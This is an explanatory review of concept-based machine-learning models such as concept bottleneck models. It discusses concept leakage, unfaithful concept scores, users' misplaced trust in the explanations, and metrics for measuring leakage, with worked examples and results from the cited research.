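# How concept-based models can mislead: leakage, unfaithful concepts, shortcuts and misplaced trust

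## How concept-based models work and what users assume about their explanations

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that makes or explains its predictions using scores for named properties that people can understand. These properties are called concepts, such as "striped chest" for a bird or "bone spurs" for an X-ray. An ordinary image classifier turns pixels into a label through many thousands of unnamed internal numbers. When a concept-based model grades a knee as severely arthritic, it gives the radiologist an explanation in terms she already uses and can dispute.

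The idea behind concept-based models predates today's neural networks. By 2009 computer-vision researchers were using human-defined attributes to recognise animals and faces, but networks trained directly from pixels to labels later became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with modern networks, and most later work starts from its design. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on such models, including two from 2020, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% of the papers deal only with images, so most of what researchers know about these models comes from image tasks.

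Criticism has grown along with the field. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list five weaknesses of models that learn from human concept labels, among them scores that carry extra information, poor links to the relevant part of the image, and corrections with unpredictable effects. They list four more for models that discover their own concepts. They also checked ten architectures for six desirable features, such as protection against extra information in the scores and robustness to small changes in the input, and found that none had all six.

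### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept encoder, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a list of scores ĉ = g(x), one per concept. The label predictor, f, takes only those scores and returns a predicted label f(ĉ). The scores are called a "bottleneck" because everything f gets from the photograph passes through them. Koh and colleagues build a CBM from an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, then adding a penalty that pushes each unit towards its concept. Training requires examples with both the true concepts c and the true label y, but the trained model needs only x.

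Two losses, or measures of error, drive the training. The label loss L_Y compares the predicted label with y, and the concept loss L_C compares each score with its true concept. Joint training adjusts g and f together to make this sum as small as possible over the training examples:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here j runs over the concepts, and the weight λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the label. As λ approaches zero, training does less and less to make the units match the concepts they are named after, and the model becomes an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knee X-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds because those values gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. A follow-up study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), kept both values, with the caveat that its results depend heavily on them.

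Sequential training first fits g to the concept annotations alone, then holds g fixed and fits f to the scores g produces. Independent training fits g in the same way but fits f to the *true* concepts, so f receives g's imperfect scores only after training.

The choice of training method determines what information a concept's score can contain. In joint training, the label loss also updates the encoder, which can change a concept's score whenever that helps predict the label. In sequential training, the encoder never sees the label, but the label predictor can still use any extra information in the scores. In independent training, the label predictor learns only how true concepts relate to labels. Knab and colleagues consider independent training usually the better choice for limiting extra information and making corrections work, although it requires true concept labels for both the encoder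 and the label predictor.

Koh and colleagues ran their bird experiments on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotations for 312 visual attributes. Each annotation came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. To remove this noise, the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left 112 concepts.

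Because of the vote, the "true concept" in these experiments is a fact about the species, and it stays the same even when the photograph does not show the wings. An encoder can therefore match the annotation "black wings" by recognising a crow from its head, which matters for much of the later research.

Koh and colleagues report these error rates on the birds:

| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
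|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | scores from a fixed encoder | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | scores that change along with it | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 17.5% | – |

Joint training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, seemingly without a trade-off, since its concepts are as accurate as those learned by the other methods. Koh and colleagues explain that joint training can refine the model's version of a concept so that it predicts the label better. Later critics questioned whether a refined "black wings" concept still means black wings. On 36,369 knee X-rays, where the models used ten clinical concepts to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models had an average error (root mean square) of 0.418, against 0.441 for the ordinary network.

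### One bird, from photograph to correction

Take a photograph of a Black-billed Cuckoo, one of the 200 species, and shrink the model to three concepts and two candidate species. The numbers are illustrative. The bill is in shadow, and the encoder returns 0.95 for "brown wings", 0.90 for "white belly" and 0.20 for "black bill". The label predictor is a weighted sum, as in the bird model of Koh and colleagues. Both species get weight 2 for the wings and 2 for the belly. The Black-billed Cuckoo gets a further weight of 4 for a black bill, while its relative, the Yellow-billed Cuckoo, gets a constant 2 instead:

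- Black-billed: 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.20 = 4.5
- Yellow-billed: 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.90 + 2 = 5.7

The model picks the species with the higher total. The standard conversion to probabilities gives the Yellow-billed Cuckoo about 77%. The model's explanation is its list of concept scores: brown wings, white belly, probably no black bill. A birder sees in the photograph that the bill is black and sets that score to 1. The Black-billed Cuckoo's total rises to 7.7, the other stays at 5.7, and the model now gives the correct species 88%. Researchers call this an intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept score and letting the model recompute the label.

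Several CUB concepts often describe the same property (red wing, brown wing, black wing), so Koh and colleagues have the user name the colour once and reset the whole group. In their sequential and joint bird models, f reads raw scores with no upper limit, so no fixed score represents certainty that a wing is black. They therefore set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores if it is present and the 5th if it is absent. When they fed f probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the joint model's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The user was simulated with the dataset's own annotations, and Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes.

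An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the thing that number describes. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may go along with arthritis without causing it, so correcting a "swelling" score can improve the predicted arthritis grade, even though making the knee swell would not give anyone arthritis. Similarly, "If the model had scored the bill as black, it would have named the other species" describes the model's behavior, but a hurried reader can mistake it for a claim about cuckoos.

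### Variants

The birder's 0.20 is a soft score, a number that can take any value in a range. A hard score is rounded to 0 or 1 before the label predictor sees it. Rounding removes most of the extra information a decimal can carry. On artificial data whose concepts were designed to be useless for predicting the label, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high label accuracy with soft scores and accuracy near chance with hard ones. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trace the problems they observed to the flexibility of soft scores, although they add that even hard scores for random, meaningless concepts can carry a surprising amount of information. Sinha and Zhang cite that paper for the opposite claim, that hard scores leak more. Soft scores remain the norm in the papers that Knab and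 colleagues surveyed.

Concept embedding models replace the single number for each concept with a vector, a list of numbers, and learn one vector for the concept's presence and another for its absence. A vector can hold more information than a single number but is much harder for the user to read. Hybrid CBMs add a residual channel, which carries information to the label predictor alongside the concepts but has no named meaning. Koh and colleagues had already considered such a channel as a remedy for missing concepts, but noted that it may carry its own version of the concept a user is correcting, which would prevent the user from changing that concept in isolation.

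Other variants need less training or annotation. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a network that is already trained. In a label-free CBM, a language model proposes the concepts and a vision-language model scores how well each image matches them.

Concept activation vectors don't require a bottleneck. An analyst searches a trained network's activations for a direction that corresponds to a concept, then tests how sensitive the predictions are to that direction. Koh and colleagues took a similar approach, using linear probes to predict bird concepts from the activations of an ordinary network. The probes got 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. They also point out that finding a concept in a network doesn't establish that the network uses it.

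### What researchers measure

Papers on these models mostly report three measures, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats as the field's stand-ins for accuracy and interpretability. Label accuracy is how often f(g(x)) matches y. Concept accuracy is how often the concept scores match the annotations. The gain from interventions is how much label accuracy rises as a real or simulated user replaces more of the predicted concepts with their true values.

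Concept accuracy can be misleading because most birds lack most attributes. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent at about 1 to 9 for the average concept, so a model that marked everything absent would match most of the annotations. They therefore also report the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct absences. On this measure, the bottleneck models score 0.92 and the probes 0.77. They caution in a footnote that a model can score well on concepts by relying on quirks of the training images if the test images share them.

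The gain from interventions is the most informative of these measures because it tests whether the label predictor uses the concepts. In the knee experiment, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others before any correction and best once all ten concepts were correct. This is expected because its label predictor had learned from true concepts.

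All of these compare a model's outputs with a set of annotations, and none involves a person reading the explanation. Knab and colleagues found that user studies of CBMs are scarce, and that those that exist often test whether people find the concept names meaningful rather than whether they can use the explanations to make decisions or find faults. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics call models "uninterpretable" without saying what measurable property they mean, which makes the claim impossible to refute. The claim that these explanations mislead needs a definition of "mislead" for the same reason.

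### A false sense of understanding

A user has a false sense of understanding when the explanation suggests something false about how the model reached its output and the user believes it.

Suppose the birder reads "probably no black bill" and concludes that the model examined the bill and misjudged it in the shadow. She has understood the model if the score did come from the bill. But the score may have come from the leaves in the background, which happened to appear with yellow-billed birds in the training photographs. In that case she has a false sense of understanding, which differs from a wrong hunch about software because the label "black bill" led her to it.

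Misunderstanding how the model reached its prediction is a different problem from a wrong prediction. In the worked example, the model named the wrong species, but if the score did come from the bill, the birder knew exactly why and could correct the error. It is worse when the species is right but her account of how the model got there is wrong, because nothing prompts her to check and she may rely on the same account for the next photograph.

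A partial explanation isn't false by itself. If a screen lists three of a model's 112 concepts and the user knows the rest were left out, what she has been told is true. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) showed participants that explanations with more concepts accounted better for a model's predictions, then asked whether they would prefer explanations of up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Someone who picks four reasonably accepts a less complete explanation in exchange for a shorter one. She is mistaken only if she later assumes that the other concepts played no part.

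Users can read more into an explanation than it conveys. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 participants explanations of two simple, fully transparent models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. The explanations were faithful, so any errors were the participants' own. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open, and they did better on the first. The formats they understood best, such as a chart of feature importance, also misled them most, and participants who read too much into an explanation tended to be overconfident about it.

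None of the formats in that study was a concept explanation, so applying the result to CBMs is an inference. It seems a fair one, because a short list of familiar words is about as easy to read as an explanation can be. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) also describes how people apply an explanation of one case to unseen and possibly unrelated ones, and become overconfident as a result.

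The definition therefore covers two situations that need different remedies, and a better model would fix only the first. In the first, the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it describes the model's computation incorrectly, so even careful readers are misled. In the second, every statement in the explanation is true, but its format can lead readers to a false conclusion. Xuan and colleagues give the example of an explanation that lists the smallest changes that would have reversed a decision. Readers may assume that the listed features are the most important ones, although nothing in the explanation states this.

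### From explanation to understanding in five premises

When the birder reads "brown wings, white belly, black bill, therefore Black-billed Cuckoo" and feels that she knows how the model works, she relies on an argument that she has probably never spelled out. It has five premises:

1. The score means what its name means.
2. The label depends on the score only through that meaning.
3. The named concepts cover what matters for the label.
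4. Changing a concept changes the prediction as it should.
5. The user can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

A concept score can fail to measure the concept it is named after in several different ways. The concept encoder may respond to the wrong evidence, such as the leaves behind the cuckoo. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* examined which parts of the input drive the concept scores and concluded that the learned concepts do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. A model can also learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it predicts the correct labels from concepts with the wrong meaning. Concept vectors and label-free models are also vulnerable to mismatches between score and name, because people do less to check that the two match, or don't check at all. High concept accuracy is some evidence that a score measures the named concept, but it is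 weak evidence in CUB, where a bird's species determines its concept annotations.

Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information about the label, or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept carries. This breaks the premise that only the concept's meaning affects the prediction. For example, if the "black bill" score is 0.93 for cuckoos and 0.97 for crows, both scores are correct by any test of concept accuracy, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the birds apart. The user sees a black bill in both cases. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if a model's "increase in tremors" score predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors and the disease are not necessarily strongly correlated in the data.

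An incomplete concept set undermines the premise that the named concepts cover what matters. The design assumes that once the concepts C are known, the input X holds almost no further information about the label Y. This is written I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a set of animal concepts that lacks "scales", which makes reptiles hard for a model to recognise. Such a model either loses accuracy or gets the missing information through leaky scores or a residual channel, so a gap in the concept list can also undermine the previous premise. Espinosa Zarlenga considers gaps normal in real datasets and argues that a useful model then needs some leakage. He adds that when concepts are missing, a user can't fully reconstruct the model's reasoning from the scores even if nothing leaks.

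The usual standard for whether a prediction changes "as it should" is the answer an expert would give from the same concepts. Koh and colleagues found that one of their own models violated this standard. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01, which weighted the label far more heavily than the concepts, made slightly larger errors after they replaced its concept scores with the true values. The errors grew because its label predictor had learned to rely on something other than the clinical concepts.

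The last premise is that users can recognise a bad explanation. If they could, the other failures would do little harm, because users would discount the explanation and look at the photograph. When they can't, they over-rely on the model and follow its output when it is wrong. Bad explanations are hard to spot on the display, since a score of 0.95 for "brown wings" looks the same whether it came from the wings, the background or the species as a whole.

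## Concept leakage: scores that carry more than the named concept

Leakage is possible because a soft score can take many values, while the true concept has only two. The extra values can encode information about the label or other concepts.

### Two forms of leakage

Researchers use mutual information to specify how much information a score should hold. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a picture is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the uncertainty about its class is one bit. A fact that settles the class has one bit of mutual information with it, a fact that leaves the odds at 50–50 has zero, and a fact that makes one class more likely without settling it falls in between.

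Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the model's score and Y for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga defines the two forms of leakage by comparing the score with the true concept:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score reveals more about the label than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score for one concept reveals more about a different concept, j, than the true value of concept i does.

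Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, but for the second form they compare two scores with each other.

The right-hand side of each inequality matters because real concepts are related. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread). High grades tend to go with late stages, so even a perfect grade score gives some information about the stage. The score leaks only if it gives more than the true grade would. A doctor who then reads the two scores as separate findings partly counts the same evidence twice.

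Task leakage lowers the label error directly, and Parisini and colleagues found that it is usually the larger of the two forms of leakage. Inter-concept leakage helps when the model predicts a concept badly, because the scores of the other concepts still contain information about it.

### An example with stripes

Suppose that pictures are either striped or plain and belong to class A or class B, with all four combinations equally common. Stripes therefore say nothing about the class. A model returns these scores:

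| Picture | "Striped" score | "Plain" score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, class A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Striped, class B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Plain, class A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Plain, class B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If we count a concept as present when its score is above 0.5, every concept prediction is correct. But the two scores add up to 1.2 for class A and 0.8 for class B, so a linear label predictor that predicts A whenever the sum is above 1 gets every class right. If we replace the scores with the true values, 1 and 0 for a striped picture and 0 and 1 for a plain one, the sum is always 1, so the predictor can no longer distinguish the classes.

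The true value of "striped" has zero bits of mutual information with the class. The "striped" score has one bit, the most possible, because each of its four values occurs for only one kind of picture. This is purely task leakage, with no inter-concept leakage between "striped" and "plain", because the true value of one determines the other. But if every class A picture showed a large object, and "large" were a third concept, the same "striped" scores would leak information about "large".

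Inspecting the label predictor's weights shows that "striped" and "plain" count equally in favour of class A, which makes no sense as a claim about stripes. The predictor is responding to the fact that both scores run 0.2 higher in class A. A user who sees only "striped 0.9, plain 0.3, class A" will probably conclude that the stripes led the model to class A.

The example also shows that leakage is a different fault from low concept accuracy, since the concept accuracy is 100% and the leakage is as large as it can be. Parisini and colleagues produced the same situation by training two CBMs on artificial images of three-dimensional shapes. The models differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss, and both got every concept and label right. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, one model still got the labels right, but the other's label accuracy fell by 67 percentage points.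 An encoder can also have poor concept accuracy without leakage. If it misreads one striped picture in five at random, its mistakes contain no information about the class.

### Leakage without joint training

Researchers first attributed leakage to joint training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found that jointly trained scores held more information about the label than the concepts did, which makes sense because the label loss also adjusts the encoder. (Sinha and Zhang credit Mahinpei and colleagues with the discovery, but Mahinpei and colleagues cite this earlier study for it.) The obvious remedy was to train the encoder without the label.

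Mahinpei and colleagues tested that remedy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images. Both concepts were now false for every image and so contained no information, and a label predictor working from the true concepts could do no better than 50%. When they trained the encoder first, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on its scores, the predictor reached 69%.

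They attribute the leakage to geometry. A concept classifier draws a boundary through the space of possible images, and its score depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. Two digits that are both "not a 4" can lie at very different distances from it, so their scores differ, and the difference carries information about what they look like. In the MNIST experiment, the "is a 4" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction along which the images vary, and the "is a 5" scores had a correlation of −0.67. Position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. A soft score preserves part of the layout of the data whatever concept it is named after, so the encoder didn't need to learn anything about odd and even numbers.

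A second experiment shows how misleading this can be when the concepts do have some relevance. Mahinpei and colleagues made an artificial dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, and trained four networks on it:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concept from input | 87.0% |
| Label from true concepts | 74.5% |
| Label from predicted concept scores | 95.9% |
| Label directly from input | 99.3% |

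The predicted concepts contained errors, yet they predicted the label much better than the true concepts did. The encoder had passed the two input features through almost unchanged. A developer who saw only the last two rows would wrongly conclude that the concepts explain nearly everything about the task, with a loss of 3.4 points. When the researchers squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy dropped from 95.9% to 89.5%, although the concepts and the task were the same. The label accuracy of a CBM with soft scores therefore depends partly on engineering choices and is poor evidence that the concepts matter.

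### Why spare capacity and decorrelation fell short

If a model leaks because its concept list is incomplete, adding an unnamed unit might capture the missing information and keep it out of the named scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent quantities, x, y and z, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The concepts were whether each quantity was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. They trained three CBMs jointly: one with all three concepts, one without the z concept, and one with a spare unit in place of the z concept.

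The model that lacked the z concept should have reached at most 75% accuracy. When x and y have the same sign, they determine the label. When their signs differ, which happens half the time, the label depends on z and the model has to guess. (Mahinpei and colleagues miscalculated this limit as about 83%, but a network they trained on the two true concepts got 75%.) With λ at 0.1 or below, the CBM scored above 90%.

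To find where the extra information was, they measured how well each unit's output predicted each concept, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Since the three concepts are independent, an "x" unit without leakage should have an AUC close to 1 for x and 0.5 for the other two.

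| Model | Named units, for their own concept | Named units, for z | Spare unit, for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts | above 0.999 | 0.64 and 0.66 (x and y units) | – |
| z missing | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.75 and 0.74 | – |
| z missing, spare unit added | above 0.999 | 0.68 and 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

The named units leaked in every model, even when the concept list was complete. The spare unit reduced the leakage only a little and did not reliably learn z. In some runs it picked up information about x and y instead. The label predictor's weights also made x look more important than it is in the rule that generated the labels.

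The other remedy, concept whitening, removes correlations between the units of a layer and aligns some of those units with named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the digits 1 to 6, with the task of deciding whether a digit was below 4. They aligned one unit with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". The model passed all three purity checks that the method's inventors had proposed, yet a small network could predict any of the three concepts from any single unit with over 95% accuracy. A network that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time, because each digit makes up roughly a sixth of the images. The researchers also chose a run in which the alignment had worked well, and in most runs it had not. One such run is still enough to show that a model can pass the checks and leak.

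Concept scores can still leak information after whitening removes the correlations between them, for two reasons. First, correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so two uncorrelated quantities can still be closely linked. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has no correlation with its square, although it determines the square completely. Second, each unit in a whitened layer produces a whole map of activations across the image. The purity checks summarised each map as a single number, but the rest of the network could use the whole map. In the final layer, the weight on the "is a 1" unit was 0.874 and the weight on the "is a 2" unit was 0.056, though the two concepts matter equally for the task.

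### Do hard scores leak?

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the decimals that caused the trouble in the striped example. The literature contradicts itself on whether rounding removes leakage altogether. Sinha and Zhang claim that hard (0 or 1) scores leak more, but they base this on an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues found the opposite.

In that experiment, the researchers took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and made each meaningless concept by randomly cutting the space of images in two. An image has the concept if it falls on one side of the cut. They then used increasing numbers of these concepts to predict whether the digit was odd or even, and averaged the results over ten runs. The soft scores did better than the hard values every time. As the number of concepts grew, the soft scores approached the 99% accuracy of a network given all the pixels, while accuracy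 with the hard values rose more and more slowly.

Even so, the hard values carried some information about odd and even, and later papers interpret this differently. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) takes it to mean that hard models leak through irrelevant concepts. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard models, by construction, can't leak, and their leakage measurements on such models were all compatible with zero.

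Applying the definition strictly resolves much of this disagreement. The hard values in the random-cut experiment were the concept labels themselves, so they could not contain more information than the true concepts. The experiment shows that enough true but meaningless facts can identify an image, which is a reason to distrust irrelevant concepts but not an example of leakage.

A *predicted* hard score can leak information only through the encoder's mistakes. Suppose an encoder wrongly labels the plain pictures in class A "striped" and gets all the others right. "Plain" now always means class B, even though every score is a 0 or a 1. If the encoder made no mistakes, the rounded score would equal the true concept and leak nothing. Parisini and colleagues avoid the problem partly because their hard models use independent training, so the label predictor can't learn to exploit the encoder's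 mistakes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that independent training also lowers accuracy, because the encoder and label predictor can't exchange information during training.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) ran a realistic test on bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They trained an ordinary CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM), then fitted a linear classifier (a probe) to predict the species from the concept scores alone. They did this once with the majority-vote labels for each species and once with the original annotations of each photograph.

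| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CBM | per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CEM | per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The best classifier Saralajew and colleagues could train on the true per-photograph annotations identified 37.5% of the birds. The CBM's rounded scores matched those annotations only about 80% of the time, yet they were enough to identify 52.1%. The rounded scores therefore contained more information about the species than the annotations did, as one would expect if the encoder's mistakes depend on the species. Some of the extra accuracy may not come from leakage, since an encoder that correctly detects a white belly the crowdworker missed would also beat the annotations. For this reason,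 the researchers treat 37% as a rough reference point rather than a ceiling.

With per-species labels, rounding the scores makes almost no difference, and leakage is harder to define. Every species has its own distinct list of 112 concepts, so the true list already identifies the bird. If a model recognised the species from the head and reported that species' list, its hard scores, taken together, would reveal no more about the species than the "true" concepts do, so by the definition there would be no leakage. But those labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A user who sees "black wings" may take it to describe the photograph in front of her, and by that standard the model's scores contain far more information than they should.

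### Why the standard training loss allows it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score from which the true concept can be recovered, but it does not penalize any other information the score contains. In information-theoretic terms, the loss encourages each score to be sufficient for its concept but does not require it to be minimal.

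The argument can be put as an equation. Everything that score j reveals about the input X splits into two parts:

I(Ĉⱼ; X) = I(Ĉⱼ; Cⱼ) + I(Ĉⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

The information a concept score carries about the input has two parts. The first is what the score reveals about its own concept, and the second is what it still reveals about the input to someone who already knows the true concept. A real bottleneck would keep the second part at zero. The standard loss increases the first part but has no term to limit the second. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes "Minimal" CBMs, which add such a term.

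The usual concept loss only weakly discourages leakage. It is lowest when every score is exactly 0 or 1, which would leave no room for other information. In the striped example, the usual cross-entropy loss is about 0.46 per picture. Sharpening the scores to 0.99 and 0.03 for striped A, and to 0.97 and 0.01 for striped B, with similar changes for the plain pictures, lowers the loss to 0.04. But the sums are now 1.02 and 0.98, so the class is still fully recoverable.

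Joint training favours keeping that small gap. With perfectly clean scores, the model can only guess the class, and the label loss is 0.69. With the sharpened leaky scores and large enough weights in the label predictor, the label loss is close to zero, so the total loss is about λ × 0.04. The leaky solution therefore has the lower total loss for any λ below about 17, and with a smaller gap this would hold at even higher values. Both values that Koh and colleagues used are far below 17. Parisini and colleagues saw much the same pattern in trained models. Leakage fell as they raised λ, but it levelled off above zero, and beyond a λ of about 10 the models often learned the label badly.

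They also found that raw scores with no upper limit leak more than probabilities, and that raising λ reduces their leakage less. Choosing a label predictor for its readability can also make the concept scores less trustworthy. Developers often choose a weighted sum because people can read its weights, but no weighted sum can express a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present". An encoder trained together with such a predictor can compensate by putting the answer into the concept scores. When Parisini and colleagues gave linear predictors a non-linear task of this kind, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, although no concept was missing from the list.

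### Leakage and open side channels

In an ordinary CBM, surplus information can reach the label predictor only through the named concept scores. A hybrid CBM also lets it through a residual channel, so the label predictor computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a set of unnamed numbers computed from the input. Espinosa Zarlenga counts what passes through this channel as leakage, but there is good reason to distinguish the two. If the developer declares the channel, the user knows that part of the prediction has no explanation in terms of concepts, and "black bill" may still mean black bill. With leakage, the surplus information is inside the concept's score, and the user has no sign that it is there. A declared channel can still make both the explanation and any corrections less useful, and adding one doesn't guarantee scores without leakage, as the spare-unit experiment showed.

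Concept embedding models (CEMs) fall between the two because the user sees one score per concept, while the label predictor reads a whole vector for each. In the bird experiment, the CEM trained on per-photograph labels identified 67.5% of species, but a probe on its visible scores identified only 52.2%. When Saralajew and colleagues gave the probe the vectors instead, it reached 68.6%, so the 15-point difference came from information the user doesn't see. The gap for the ordinary CBM was only one to four points, and some of that may come from differences in how the probe and the model's label predictor learned.

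A model with a side channel can have low leakage scores and still mislead, so a low score is reassuring only when the label predictor uses only the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both kinds of leakage for four architectures, in a single run of each. The ordinary CBM scored 0.052 for task leakage, and the CEM and a probabilistic variant each scored roughly twice that. An energy-based model, ECBM, scored 0.002, and its inter-concept leakage was zero to four decimal places. Its scores were this low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

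## Measuring and reducing leakage

### Surplus accuracy

If a model predicts labels more accurately than anyone could from the true concepts, its scores must contain something extra. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the size of this surplus as their measure of leakage:

Λ = max(A_model − A_true, 0)

Here A_model is the model's label accuracy, and A_true is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. An experiment with this measure used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with eight concepts such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". These concepts don't distinguish T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, which are all tops, and a predictor given the true concepts got 60% of the labels right. An ordinary CBM got 91%, a surplus of 31 points.

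The measure works only when the true concepts leave the label uncertain. On CUB with majority-vote annotations, the true concepts identify the species every time, so no model can have a surplus, however much its scores leak. A model's ordinary mistakes can also hide leakage. If leaked information adds ten points of accuracy and misread concepts remove ten, the surplus doesn't change.

Kalampalikis and colleagues estimated A_true with linear classifiers, which can't learn every rule that connects concepts to labels. When a classifier misses a rule, the estimate is too low, which makes the surplus look larger than it is.

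### Impurity scores

Surplus accuracy gives one number for the whole model. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, instead examine what each score reveals about every concept. They train a small network to predict true concept j from score i alone, and record its AUC as πᵢⱼ. They then repeat this with the true value of concept i in place of the score, which gives π*ᵢⱼ. For k concepts, the oracle impurity score (OIS) is the distance between the two sets of results:

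OIS = (2/k) · √( Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − π*ᵢⱼ)² )

Two AUCs can differ by at most 0.5, so the factor 2/k keeps the OIS between 0 and 1.

In the striped example, where the "striped" score revealed the class, the OIS is 0 because the true values of "striped" and "plain" already determine each other and the formula doesn't include the label. We can then add a third concept, "large", that is true of exactly the class A pictures and has a clean score. The "striped" and "plain" scores both predict "large" perfectly, while their true values would do no better than chance, so the OIS is (2/3) · √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.47. The scores leak just as much in both cases, but the OIS detects the leak only when the extra information matches a concept on the list.

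The OIS also rises when a score contains too little information about its own concept. Suppose an encoder returns hard scores for two unrelated concepts, each present in half the pictures, and gets each one wrong at random one time in five. Nothing leaks, but each score predicts its own concept with an AUC of 0.8 instead of 1, and the OIS is 0.28.

Information about a concept can also be spread over several scores that reveal little individually. To measure this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose the niche impurity score (NIS). For each concept, they exclude the scores whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold, then measure how well a network predicts the concept from the remaining scores. The NIS is the average AUC over all concepts and thresholds from 0 to 1. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which reports leakage with both metrics, an NIS of 0.5 means no impurity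 and 1 means concept information is dispersed across many scores. But the NIS has no baseline for the true concepts, so real relationships between concepts raise it even without leakage.

To test both scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues generated 3,000 examples of five mildly correlated concepts, with clean and leaky versions of the concept scores. In the clean version, a concept's score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. For the leaky version, they divided each range into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and placed the score in the matching slot. Each leaky score therefore showed which of the five concepts were present, while concept accuracy remained perfect.

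| Measure | Clean scores | Leaky scores |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is purer) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| NIS (lower is purer) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is purer) | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is purer) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

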